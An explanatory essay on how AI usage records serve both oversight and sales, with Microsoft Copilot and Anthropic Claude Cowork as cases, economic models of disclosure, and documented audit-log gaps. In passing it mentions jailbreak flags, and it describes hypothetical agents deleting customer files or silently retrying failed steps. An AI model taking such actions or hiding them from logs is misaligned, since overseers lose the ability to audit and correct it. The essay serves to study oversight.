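# Conflicts of interest when the same AI usage records serve oversight and sales

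## What does it mean for one set of records to serve both oversight and sales?

Companies that sell AI products usually design them to record how they are used. An organisation that buys an AI assistant can search these records to see which employee asked it for help, when, and which files the assistant opened. This is oversight when the purpose is to check for harm or rule-breaking. The seller and buyer can also count the same activity to argue that the product is worth its price, which serves sales when the purpose is to persuade someone to buy, renew or add licences. The two uses can conflict because the company that gains from an impressive count often also decides what the records contain.

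Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant that Microsoft sells for use in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. It is a good first example because Microsoft has published detailed documentation of how Copilot's usage records are used for both oversight and sales.

### One request, two paths

Suppose an analyst at an insurance company opens a draft contract in Word and asks Copilot to summarise it. Microsoft software called the orchestrator receives the prompt, coordinates safety checks and, according to Microsoft, logs the interaction for auditing. This creates an entry in the audit log of Purview, Microsoft's suite of compliance tools. Microsoft says the entry includes the user, the time, the program used (here Word), and a reference to every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed to write its answer. For each file, the entry gives the name, the address, any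 sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. Separate flags mark jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get round the model's safeguards, and hostile instructions hidden in a file.

The audit log entry contains identification numbers for the prompt and the summary, but not their text. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that the text is stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. An investigator can retrieve it with eDiscovery, a search tool for legal and compliance cases. When Microsoft writes elsewhere that the audit log captures prompts and responses, it must mean that the log records that they occurred, not what they said.

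The Copilot Dashboard, which charts how a company's employees use the assistant, also counts the request. Under Microsoft's March 2025 definitions, the request adds one to the number of Word summaries and one to total Copilot actions, and it makes the analyst an "active user" in any 28-day window that includes it. It also counts toward an estimate of the hours in which Copilot assisted employees. None of the dashboard's metrics identifies the contract.

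This data is telemetry, which a product automatically records and sends about its own operation and use. An event is one recorded occurrence, such as a prompt, a file access or a tool call (a step in which an AI system operates another program). An oversight record, usually an audit log, is a set of events kept so that a person can check what a system did. A value report is a dashboard, study or bill that uses recorded events to show what a product is worth. The vendor, here Microsoft, sells the AI product and usually writes its records. The deployer, here the insurance company, buys and uses the product.

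Microsoft is open about the commercial purpose of its value reports. *Copilot Control System measurement and reporting* lists return on investment as one subject of the reports and suggests that customers use them to forecast future licensing requirements. *Track Adoption Trends and Export Insights with Copilot and Agent Analytics* offers a comparison of the customer's adoption with that of the top 10% and top 25% of peer companies, and recommends looking for groups where more support or licensing would have the most effect. By May 2026 Microsoft had extended the dashboard to employees who use Copilot Chat without a Copilot licence, and the heaviest users among them are obvious candidates for one. None of this is improper, because a deployer that pays for thousands of licences has good reason to check whether employees use them, and may find that they don't.

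### Three ways to arrange the records

How easily a sales interest could affect an oversight record depends partly on how the two kinds of record are connected.

In the simplest arrangement, the compliance officer and the adoption manager read the same store of records, so data missing from it is missing for both, even if someone removed it to suit only one of them. A vendor can instead have the product send each event, or parts of it, to both an audit log and a separate analytics database. Someone can then shorten or redefine one store without changing the other, but an event that the product never recorded is missing from both. Finally, two parties can keep records independently. For example, the vendor's software can keep one set while a network monitor that the deployer controls keeps another. Comparing the two sets can then reveal something that one party never recorded.

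Copilot's documentation supports the arrangement with two stores. Microsoft says it keeps Copilot usage data in several places. In the FAQ for its usage report, it says it built the audit data for security and compliance and does not intend it for usage reporting. A customer who counts prompts or active users from the audit log may get numbers that differ from the official ones, and Microsoft does not promise to reconcile them.

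It is less clear whether the two stores receive copies of one event or two separate recordings of one request. Possible delays in the usage report suggest separate recordings, at least in some programs. The report depends on data that Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote and Outlook upload from the user's side, so a user who goes offline right after using Copilot may show up late. The orchestrator instead logs requests inside Microsoft's cloud service. If the recordings are separate, a fault in one need not recur in the other, and a mismatch might alert a careful administrator. They would still not be independent, since Microsoft's software writes both.

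Customers sometimes undo the separation themselves. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Usage Report APIs Available* (2024) found the official usage data too thin to show whether expensive licences were justified, and advised that companies would often do better to analyse the audit records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Audit Events to Determine Level of Copilot Activity* (2024) describes how Joe Stocker, an outside expert on Microsoft's products, fed Copilot audit events to ChatGPT and reported that use had dropped once the novelty wore off. A deployer that works this way uses its audit log for both oversight and sales, whatever Microsoft intended. Microsoft's own reports may also draw on a store that holds more than counts. Practical 365's *Copilot Usage Data Isn't Sufficiently Granular, but the aiInteractionHistory API Might Help* offers an informed guess that the interface through which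 customers can extract full prompts and responses reads the same datastore as the reports in Viva Insights, the Microsoft product that contains the dashboard.

Microsoft comes closer to a single store of records with Agent 365, its product for managing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with several steps. Microsoft says Agent 365 collects data on what agents do while they run and uses it for both oversight and analytics. Administrators get usage trends and performance signals, while Microsoft's compliance and security tools use the relevant parts of the data to monitor and investigate. Both uses draw on the same collected data, even if it isn't all stored in one database.

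Microsoft Purview can log an employee's interactions with another company's AI application by inspecting browser or network traffic. If that company also keeps a log, there are two records of the same activity from different companies, the closest thing to independent records in the documentation. Microsoft charges for the Purview entries by the number of records, and the customer has to turn on billing first. Entries about Microsoft's own Copilots come with the standard audit service, but Microsoft is the only company recording that activity.

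### The choices between a request and a record

Before the analyst's request appears in either record, someone has to decide which events to log, which fields to include, how long to keep the data, how to add up the events and who may see them.

The number of active users depends on which actions Microsoft counts. In Word, a user has to submit a prompt to Copilot, not just open its pane. Microsoft has revised the list of qualifying actions several times. Since 11 December 2025, it has also counted users who only view certain documents in Loop, a shared workspace, if Copilot's note-taking agent generated them in a Teams meeting. Such a change can raise the number of active users even if nobody prompts Copilot more often. Microsoft doesn't explain the change. It may have wanted a higher number, or just a fuller count of real use. Oversight records also depend on decisions about what to include.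 Microsoft doesn't log some channels in Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom agents. For agents from other developers, Agent 365 receives whatever the customer or the developer decides to send.

What a record can be used for depends on which fields it contains. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports a fault in which Copilot could use a file but the audit event omitted the file's name. Someone counting events would not have noticed the fault, because the event was still logged, but someone checking whether Copilot had opened a particular contract would have missed the access.

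Usage data has a similar default lifetime whether it is used for oversight or sales. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for 180 days by default, depending on licence and configuration, and the usage report and the dashboard's trend lines also go back about six months. The deployer, as well as the vendor, can reduce what the oversight record contains. An administrator can switch off audit logging in Purview for the whole organisation, and can set the retention period for the text of prompts and responses to zero days.

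Totals deliberately leave out detail, and the same events can give very different impressions depending on how someone groups them. Office 365 for IT Pros published the output of a 90-day usage report for an organisation with 100 licensed users. Of these, 97 had used Copilot in at least one program, 61 in Word, 43 in Excel and 12 in PowerPoint. Using it once in the 90 days was enough to be counted. Aggregation also protects employees. According to a Microsoft notice in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Copilot Analytics*, the dashboard's export replaces each name with a code and gives totals by week.

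The biggest difference is in who has access. Compliance staff need a special role to read the text of prompts and responses in Purview's activity explorer. The dashboard is meant to reach senior leaders. In March 2025 Microsoft gave them access automatically in organisations with at least 2,500 users and a single main reporting line, unless an administrator objected. In its 2026 documentation, Microsoft describes settings that let administrators decide who can see the dashboard, exclude people from its data and set the smallest group it will show. The executives who decide on a renewal may therefore see the dashboard's counts routinely, but see an audit entry only after something has gone wrong.

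### Who has a conflict of interest

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) described them as conditions in which a secondary interest, typically money, tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's health. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* builds on his work and stresses that the conflict lies in the situation, so it exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. This definition is practical because outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and even people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The secondary interest is usually a normal one, such as wanting to earn money or advance in a profession,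 and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the duty.

The primary duty in keeping records of AI use is to maintain an oversight record that people can rely on. A conflict of interest is any secondary interest that could bias how that duty is carried out, whether or not it does. A vendor that supplies an audit log for security and compliance has invited customers to depend on it, and most of them cannot check the log against anything else. To that extent, the vendor has taken on the duty, even if a software company, unlike a doctor, owes its loyalty to its shareholders.

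Usage data also serves the vendor's secondary interest, because it helps persuade investors as well as customers. In July 2026, Microsoft announced more than 30 million paid Copilot seats and weekly engagement on par with Outlook and Teams, CRN reported in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*.

A deployer's manager who championed the purchase can also have a conflict of interest. The National Academies count professional advancement among secondary interests, and someone who argued for several thousand licences looks better if adoption is high and incidents are few. The conflict matters most when the manager also helps decide the logging settings or who appears on the dashboard.

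Consultants who help a deployer introduce the product may depend directly on the usage figures. Microsoft's Copilot specialisation, a credential for partner firms, requires a firm to show growth of 1,000 monthly active Copilot users and five net new Copilot customers within twelve months. Partners also do oversight work. Microsoft's *Frontier Accelerate for Copilot* describes a single type of engagement in which a partner may set up security and governance controls, train users and drive adoption. Cloud9 Insight's *The New Microsoft Commercial Partner Incentives Guide for FY27*, written by one such partner, says that Microsoft's rewards now focus on usage and not just on purchases. Microsoft's *Elevate Copilot & Security CSP Deployment Accelerator Pilot*, which ran from April to June 2026 for schools and non-profit organisations, instead paid partners for submitting proof, signed by the customer,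 that they had done the agreed work. A consultant paid this way still wants the customer to be pleased, but has less to gain from higher usage figures.

A conflict of interest does not prove that records have been distorted. Even when records have a gap and the vendor has a commercial interest in it, that interest may not have caused the gap. The text missing from Copilot's audit entries is an example. A vendor might prefer that its mistakes be harder to find, but prompts can contain medical details, salaries and legal advice, and keeping them in a mailbox that few people may search protects the employees who wrote them. The National Academies would call a clash between privacy and full disclosure a conflict of obligation, since both are duties. Showing that a sales interest caused the gap would require more evidence, such as internal messages about the decision or a pattern of gaps that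 occur where they help sales and seldom elsewhere.

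## Why would a sales use change what the records say?

A sales use can change an oversight record even if everyone involved is honest and every entry is true. Economists have described several ways this could happen, using models of teachers, fruit sellers and prosecutors. Those models show only what people would have reason to do, and are not evidence that any vendor has done it.

### Effort moves to the rewarded task

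Engineers at a software company may have to choose between spending an afternoon on the usage dashboard, which helps win renewals, and checking that the audit log records every file access, which few customers will notice. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this kind of choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with measured performance, and the worker decides how to divide their effort.

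Holmstrom and Milgrom used the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores as one example. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

Suppose a team will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how it splits them between usage reporting and keeping the audit log complete, meaning that the log contains every event of the relevant kind. The value of the work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the company adds a small bonus for usage reporting, every hour on completeness costs the team money, and a team that cares only about pay and effort will stop working on it. The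 team may work 50 hours instead of 40, but the value of the work falls to 50 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that the best contract has no bonus when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task (here, completeness) and an hour on either task is equally burdensome to the worker.

The result is milder when the two tasks are not perfect substitutes. If we ignore measurement error and assume that one more unit of either task is worth 1 to the employer, their formula for the best bonus reduces to 1 − c. Here c is how much harder a further unit of the unmeasured task becomes when the worker does more of the measured task, divided by how much harder it becomes when the worker does more of the unmeasured task. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, c might be 0.5, and the best bonus is 0.5. If measured work makes unmeasured work easier, c might be −0.5, and the best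 bonus is 1.5. Logging could fit either case. Code that captures a prompt for the dashboard can also capture it for the audit log, but an hour spent designing a chart does not improve the log.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in fast food. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive based on sales or profit, although the restaurants are otherwise very similar. According to the theory, this is because a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the upkeep and reputation of a restaurant that belongs to someone else.

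The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured results, and Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it best suited to pay over a short period, such as a month or a quarter. Few software engineers earn a bonus for each active user. Microsoft's consulting partners come closer to that arrangement, since one of their credentials requires growth in monthly active Copilot users. A vendor as a whole is also in the worker's position if customers renew because of usage figures and never examine the log. But a deployer can measure the log's completeness by making a hundred known requests and counting how many appear, and a vendor that expects such tests has a reason to spend time on completeness.

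### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

A vendor can neglect records without deciding to hide anything, but it may also choose to withhold a damaging record it has. Two papers from 1981 explain why withholding should fail against an alert buyer.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but can stay vague or silent. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, the buyer should take a promise of "at least six" to mean exactly six.

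The same reasoning applies to a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, if buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 0.5, so sellers with quality above 0.5 would get a higher price by publishing their results. The remaining silent sellers would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and the average would fall to 0.125. This would continue until only a seller with quality 0 had nothing to gain from publishing.

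In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has many pieces of data and can withhold any of them but not misstate them. If the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. By this reasoning, a company that receives a vendor's figures for completed tasks but none for failures should assume the failures are as bad as they could be.

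These results depend on what the buyer knows and can check. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has the information, and they can verify any claim afterwards at no cost. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." For an AI log, that would mean already knowing whether the log is complete. Buyers also have to know what to ask for. Grossman gave the example of a house, which can have too many defects for a buyer to list. Someone who has never heard of an AI agent failing at a step and retrying without reporting it won't notice that the log has no field for retries.

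Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few observations, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a product has ten scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best three average about 0.82, although all ten average 0.5. Milgrom's buyer allows for this by assuming that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three. A busy executive who takes the three scores as typical will badly overrate the product.

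### When records may be missing for innocent reasons

Silence is harder to interpret when the seller may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price without harming its earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the managers have the information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and showed that it leads to partial disclosure, in which managers publish good results and withhold bad ones, and investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad results or none.

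We can work this out for quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability that the seller has evidence of the product's quality, and let t be the cutoff below which sellers hide it. Buyers who hear nothing could be facing a seller without evidence, which happens with probability 1 − p and means an average quality of 0.5. Or they could be facing a seller who is hiding a result below t, which happens with probability pt and means an average quality of t/2. The price they will pay after silence is the weighted average:

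[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A seller exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so this price must equal t. Solving the equation gives

t = √(1 − p) ÷ [1 + √(1 − p)]

| Chance that evidence exists | Sellers hide results below | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Better record-keeping reduces hiding, but slowly. Evidence would have to exist in about 99.99% of cases before the cutoff below which sellers stay silent fell to 0.01. Sellers without evidence average 0.5, which raises the price buyers will pay when a seller is silent. Sellers with poor results therefore benefit from being mistaken for sellers without evidence.

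The last column shows how often a silent seller is hiding a poor result. In the 50% case, every seller with a poor result hides it, but 71% of the silent sellers have nothing to show, so an auditor who accused them all would usually be wrong. In the 90% case, the same accusation would be right about two times in three. To judge a gap in an AI log, an auditor therefore needs to know how often records of that kind are missing for ordinary reasons, such as expired retention periods, bugs or users working offline.

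Whatever the value of p, buyers in this model pay 0.5 on average, which matches the average quality. Sellers with poor results gain at the expense of sellers who truly have no records, who receive 0.41 in the 50% case for products worth 0.5 on average. A vendor with a good product therefore has a commercial reason to keep better logs. A price that is right on average is less useful to an overseer, because an audit is meant to identify which products are bad.

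Jung and Kwon also described how withholding can come to light. If investors learn of bad news from another source, managers may publish a result that is poor but better than investors now fear, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Similarly, if employees report that an AI agent has been deleting customer files, a vendor that had said nothing might produce a log showing that the agent deleted only twelve. If the log is genuine, the vendor could have produced it earlier.

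### Designing the record in advance

A vendor usually decides what its product will log before it knows how well the product will work for a particular customer. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a seller can benefit from choosing what gets measured, even if the seller reports the results truthfully and the buyer knows exactly how the seller made that choice. In their main example, a prosecutor decides which investigations to carry out and must then report the full outcome to a judge.

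Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI products are fit for a buyer's purpose, and that the buyer adopts a product if it is at least 50% likely to be fit. Without a record, the buyer adopts none of them, since each is only 30% likely to be fit. With a perfectly accurate record, the buyer adopts the 300 fit products. The seller can get more products adopted with a less accurate record, perhaps one that shows whether an agent finished its tasks but not whether an employee had to redo them. The seller does best if all 300 fit products and 300 of the 700 unfit ones get a "good" record. A product with a "good" record is then exactly 50% likely to be fit, so the buyer adopts all 600, twice as many as with the accurate record.

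The seller cannot raise adoption above 60%. If the design gave one more unfit product a "good" record, the chance that a product with a good record is fit would fall below 50%, and the buyer would adopt none. More generally, a rational buyer's beliefs after seeing the record must average to the belief held beforehand. Here the buyer is 50% confident that the product is fit in 60% of cases and certain that it is unfit in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. When there are two outcomes, as here, the highest possible adoption rate is the starting probability divided by the buyer's threshold, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

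The seller's record doesn't help the buyer make more correct decisions. With no record, the buyer does best by rejecting every product, which is the right decision 700 times in 1,000. With the record, the buyer is right about 300 of the 600 adopted products and all 400 rejected ones, which is again 700. An overseer who has to rely on the same record is worse off than with an accurate one. Every product with a "bad" record is unfit, but so are half of those with a "good" record, so an overseer who wants to find every unfit product has to investigate all 600 with "good" records.

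A more demanding buyer is misled less often. If the buyer insists on 90% confidence, the seller can give a "good" record to only about 33 of the 700 unfit products, and adoption rises from 30% to just 33%. Matthew Robertson studied judges who regard a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. The prosecutor still gains from designing the investigation even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion. Likewise, a vendor that underestimates how careful its customers are could design a record that persuades none of them.

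The seller also needs a good estimate of how many products are fit. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows the probability of guilt but keeps it for the experienced judge. If only 250 of the 1,000 products are fit and the seller uses the design above, about 321 unfit products also get "good" records. A product with a "good" record then has a 44% chance of being fit, and a buyer who knows that only 250 are fit adopts nothing. A vendor unsure about its new product would be wise to make the record more accurate than the original calculation suggests.

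Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the seller commits to a design, that the buyer knows it, and that the seller does not distort the results. They consider these assumptions reasonable where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. The assumptions also fit trial versions of software, because buyers see the results for themselves. They fit AI logs less well, because vendors often make a partial commitment by documenting their fields but can revise them later, as Microsoft has done with the actions that make someone an active Copilot user. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a seller who cannot commit never gains more than the seller in their model. That limit applies when buyers draw the right conclusions from the design. Buyers who don't know the design, and take every "good" record at face value, could be persuaded to adopt all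 1,000 products.

### Repeat sales, liability and checking

Grossman left out repeat business to give sellers the greatest temptation to mislead. But most AI vendors sell subscriptions and want customers to renew. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, builds on an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain quality because they expect profitable future sales. Suppose a vendor could earn an extra $2 million now by leaving failures out of its log, but would lose future business worth $10 million if the customer found out. Honesty is more profitable if the chance of discovery is above 20%. The threat of losing future business protects customers well against faults they are likely to notice, such as an assistant that keeps crashing. Events missing from the log are much harder to discover. The threat is also weaker when switching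 vendors is expensive, because customers may stay even after learning of an omission.

Warranties are another possible remedy. Grossman showed that when buyers can't judge quality directly, a seller can offer to compensate them for visible failures. If a system is worth $100,000 to a customer when it works and $40,000 when it fails, a full warranty pays $60,000 after a failure. A full warranty makes the product's quality irrelevant to the buyer, so a buyer should be suspicious of a seller who offers less. A vendor could promise to pay whenever an investigation finds that the log is missing an event. But such a warranty works only if both sides can see the failure and the customer can't cause it. Missing events are often invisible, and a deployer's own administrators can switch off logging. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more often, and noted that he could buy insurance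 against theft but not from the company that sold him a burglar alarm.

Legal liability gives vendors a reason to keep records that could help their defence and to avoid creating records that could be used against them. Grossman argues that under broad duties to disclose, a seller who fears being sued for an omission may disclose so much irrelevant material that buyers can no longer find what matters.

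All of these calculations change if the buyer can check the log against another source. Independent evidence makes a withheld result more likely to come out and gives the buyer information that the seller did not design. A sample of known requests is enough to estimate how often events are missing from the log, as long as the vendor can't tell which requests are in the sample.

### The case for sharing one record

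The same economics also supports using one record for both purposes, partly because good logs cost money. Suppose a thorough log costs a deployer $100,000 a year. If it is worth $60,000 for oversight and $70,000 for managing adoption, neither use justifies the cost alone, but together they do. This assumes that both uses need largely the same events, which is the case where Holmstrom and Milgrom's c is negative and rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. Removing the sales use to keep oversight independent could then leave overseers with a poorer log, or none.

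Regular use also exposes faults in the records. Compliance staff may not open an audit log until something has gone wrong, and by then the relevant entries may have expired. An adoption manager who checks the figures every week will quickly notice if Word activity drops to zero. Someone whose bonus depends on adoption will also press the vendor to record every prompt, which overseers also want. But such attention only catches faults that change the figures, so it would not have caught the missing file names in Copilot's audit entries.

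A single record also makes it harder for a vendor to give different accounts to different people. If a vendor tells a buyer that its agent completed 10,000 tasks, it can hardly tell an auditor later that it kept no record of them. If it keeps separate records for sales and oversight, it can attribute a mismatch to different definitions or delays, often truthfully. In the disclosure model, the sales claim raises the probability that evidence exists. If that probability rises from 50% to 99%, the cutoff below which the vendor hides results falls from 0.41 to 0.09. This benefit is limited to what the sales claim covers. A count of completed tasks shows that the vendor recorded completions, but not that it recorded the errors employees later had to correct.

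The case for sharing records is therefore strongest for basic facts about use, such as who used the assistant, when, and in which program. Overseers and salespeople both want these facts, and a mistake in them is likely to annoy somebody. The case is weakest for failures, near misses and corrections by employees, which matter a great deal to overseers but seldom help sell a product. The danger is greatest when the people responsible for sales also choose what to record about failures and nobody else can check.

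Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on job design offers a way to keep some of the advantages of sharing. In their model, an employer with two workers should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one and the hardest to the other, and should never make both responsible for the same task. The employer can then offer the first worker a strong bonus without tempting them to neglect the harder-to-measure tasks, which belong to the second. A company could likewise pay one team bonuses for adoption and have another, on a fixed salary, decide what the log must contain, even if both read the same data. Holmstrom and Milgrom recognised that some tasks cannot be divided this way, because a production worker can always trade care for speed. An engineer who writes the code for both the dashboard and the audit log can make the same trade.

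## What do vendors' logs of AI use leave out?

An event can drop out of a log at any point between when it happens and when someone looks for it. Selective logging means recording, keeping or exporting some kinds of event and not others. The term covers programming mistakes and default settings that keep costs down as well as deliberate concealment, so a gap alone doesn't show why events are missing.

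### How an event goes missing

The simplest gap is an event that nobody defined. Many AI products describe their events in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does and sending the records elsewhere. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) reviewed the standard's draft vocabulary for AI and found no field for whether a person approved an agent's action. Someone investigating why an agent deleted a folder would want to know that early on. Four of the five agents Kovrr tested record it anyway, under their own field names. Kovrr sells a product meant to fill such gaps, but the vocabulary is public, so anyone can check it.

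A product can also fail to log events that its documentation says it logs. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio listed an audit entry for each time someone changed an agent's login settings, changed the logging of its conversations, shared it or published it. In late August 2025 Copilot Studio logged none of these four actions, according to Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Datadog says that Microsoft reproduced the problem and fixed the logging of all four by early October, but that the logging of two became unreliable again by November. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the later problem, and the only evidence for it is from tests by Datadog, which sells log monitoring.

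Some logs record that an event happened but omit its content unless the customer asks for it. In a course for administrators, Anthropic explains that its programming agent, Claude Code, exports only operational data by default. The customer's engineers have to opt in to include the text of prompts. Privacy is a good reason for this default, and for leaving the text of prompts out of Copilot's audit entries.

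Sampling saves storage by keeping only a fraction of events. Kovrr notes that Dapper, the system Google described in 2010 for tracing requests through its servers, kept one trace in 1,024. Google built Dapper to find slow software, and sampling works well for that. At that rate, a fault that slows 100,000 requests a day would still appear in about 98 samples, but a single unauthorised action by an agent would have a 99.9% chance of leaving no record. Kovrr doesn't cite any AI vendor that samples its audit log this way, and says only that OpenTelemetry allows it.

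Retention periods remove events that the product did record. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes an export that reaches back 180 days. Customers can also have Claude conversations deleted after as little as 30 days. This setting applies to the whole organisation, so if one regulated team needs a short period, everyone gets it. If an organisation has turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, transcripts of agent sessions on employees' computers last only 30 days, even if the organisation chose a longer period for other content. That limit probably comes from a rule meant to protect patients, but it means that an investigator who hears of a problem in the sixth week after a session will find no transcript.

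An event may also be missing because nobody switched on the export or because the log does not cover that version of the product. Claude Cowork has had both kinds of gap. Events can also be missing because the customer bought a cheaper plan, as happened with Microsoft's email logs.

### The file names missing from Copilot's audit log

The fault that left file names out of Copilot's audit entries seems to have lasted at least a year. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the start-up Zenity, pointed it out in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, independently found it by accident on 4 July 2025, when he was testing a feature that relied on the log and noticed that some file accesses were missing. He reported it to Microsoft.

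According to Korman's account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft began trying to reproduce the fault on 7 July, and Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the fault.

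The accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman called the log empty, and heise online wrote of an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros described a narrower gap, in which the log recorded the event but not the file's name. When it tested Copilot after the fix, the audit entry listed the files, and the separate record in the user's mailbox now seemed to list them too.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many entries the fault affected. Korman says it could happen without any intent to avoid the log, and concludes that any organisation using Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log. He could not show an accidental case because Copilot had cut the older chats from his history. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* classes the fault as unintentional, but a machine made that classification and Korman's post is the only report behind it.

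Microsoft gave two reasons for not issuing a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a known vulnerability. It first told Korman that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman replied that this contradicted Microsoft's own policy. About a year earlier, heise online reported, Microsoft had promised CVEs for critical faults in its cloud services even when customers need do nothing. Microsoft then said it had rated this fault "important", one level below "critical". Korman concedes that this reason fits the policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. Neither he nor heise online reports any reason for not telling customers in some other way.

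These accounts give no evidence that a sales interest caused the fault. A programming error is enough to explain it, and the error did not improve any usage figure, since the dashboard does not count which files Copilot reads. The company may have taken a year to fix the gap because it prioritized what buyers notice, or because its engineers missed a conference talk or thought the fault minor.

Microsoft had a clearer interest in keeping quiet, because it sells Copilot to hospitals and other regulated customers who rely on the log. But the rule it cited was older than Korman's report and applied to every fault of that severity, so staff could have reached the same decision without considering sales. Whatever the motive, Microsoft's silence left customers who didn't otherwise know about the fault with no reason to search the stored text of prompts from the affected months before it expired.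 That search could have shown them which documents employees had asked about.

### Claude Cowork before and after its audit record

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can read and change files in folders that an employee connects to it, and can operate other programs. An archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* from 27 March 2026 describes it as a research preview, switched on by default for organisations on those two plans. Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs, its data exports or the Compliance API, which customers' security software uses to collect records of Claude use. Conversation histories stayed on employees' computers, where administrators could not manage or export them centrally.

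On the same page, Anthropic said owners could track usage, costs and tool activity by exporting events through OpenTelemetry, but that this did not replace audit logging. It told customers who needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

The events that Claude Cowork exports are useful for both oversight and sales. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, they include every tool call, whether it succeeded, whether the user approved it, and the estimated cost of each request to the model. Some older versions of the desktop app also sent the text of prompts and responses unless an administrator prevented it.

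Current versions leave that text out by default, along with tool inputs, which show which files Claude read or changed. An administrator can restore both with a setting on each employee's device, but sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app never export the text. Kovrr's test had similarly found that Cowork sent prompt text from one version of the app but not from another. Whatever the setting, the exports include some identifying details, such as the user's email address and the paths of connected folders. An overseer relying on the defaults therefore can't learn which contract an agent rewrote, although a manager can learn that it made 300 tool calls last week and roughly what they cost.

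Anthropic later extended the Compliance API to Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, which it said "closes a gap". Compliance staff can now retrieve a transcript of each session's prompts, responses and tool activity, linked to a verified user. The announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, is undated, but the March page shows that the change came after 27 March 2026.

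The coverage began as a trial (beta) for Enterprise customers. It left out Claude Code on the web, Claude Code used through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions that run on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has since described coverage of other products in *Retrieve session transcripts*, including Claude's browser extension and its add-ins for Microsoft and Google office programs. But *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* still lists Claude Code only on the command line and in the desktop app, and lists the API as available only to Enterprise customers and users of the developer platform. A company on the Team plan can export Cowork's events but cannot retrieve these transcripts.

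Even Enterprise customers have to turn the API on. Anthropic's course for administrators warns that two kinds of record exist only from that moment: the activity feed, which lists who did what and when, and the transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines. Suppose a company gives its staff Cowork on 1 May and turns on the API on 1 June. If an agent on an employee's laptop deleted a client's files on 10 May, the API will have no transcript of it, and Anthropic cannot create one afterwards. Turning the API off for a month also leaves a month's gap in these records. Anthropic does not list ordinary chats among the records that are lost.

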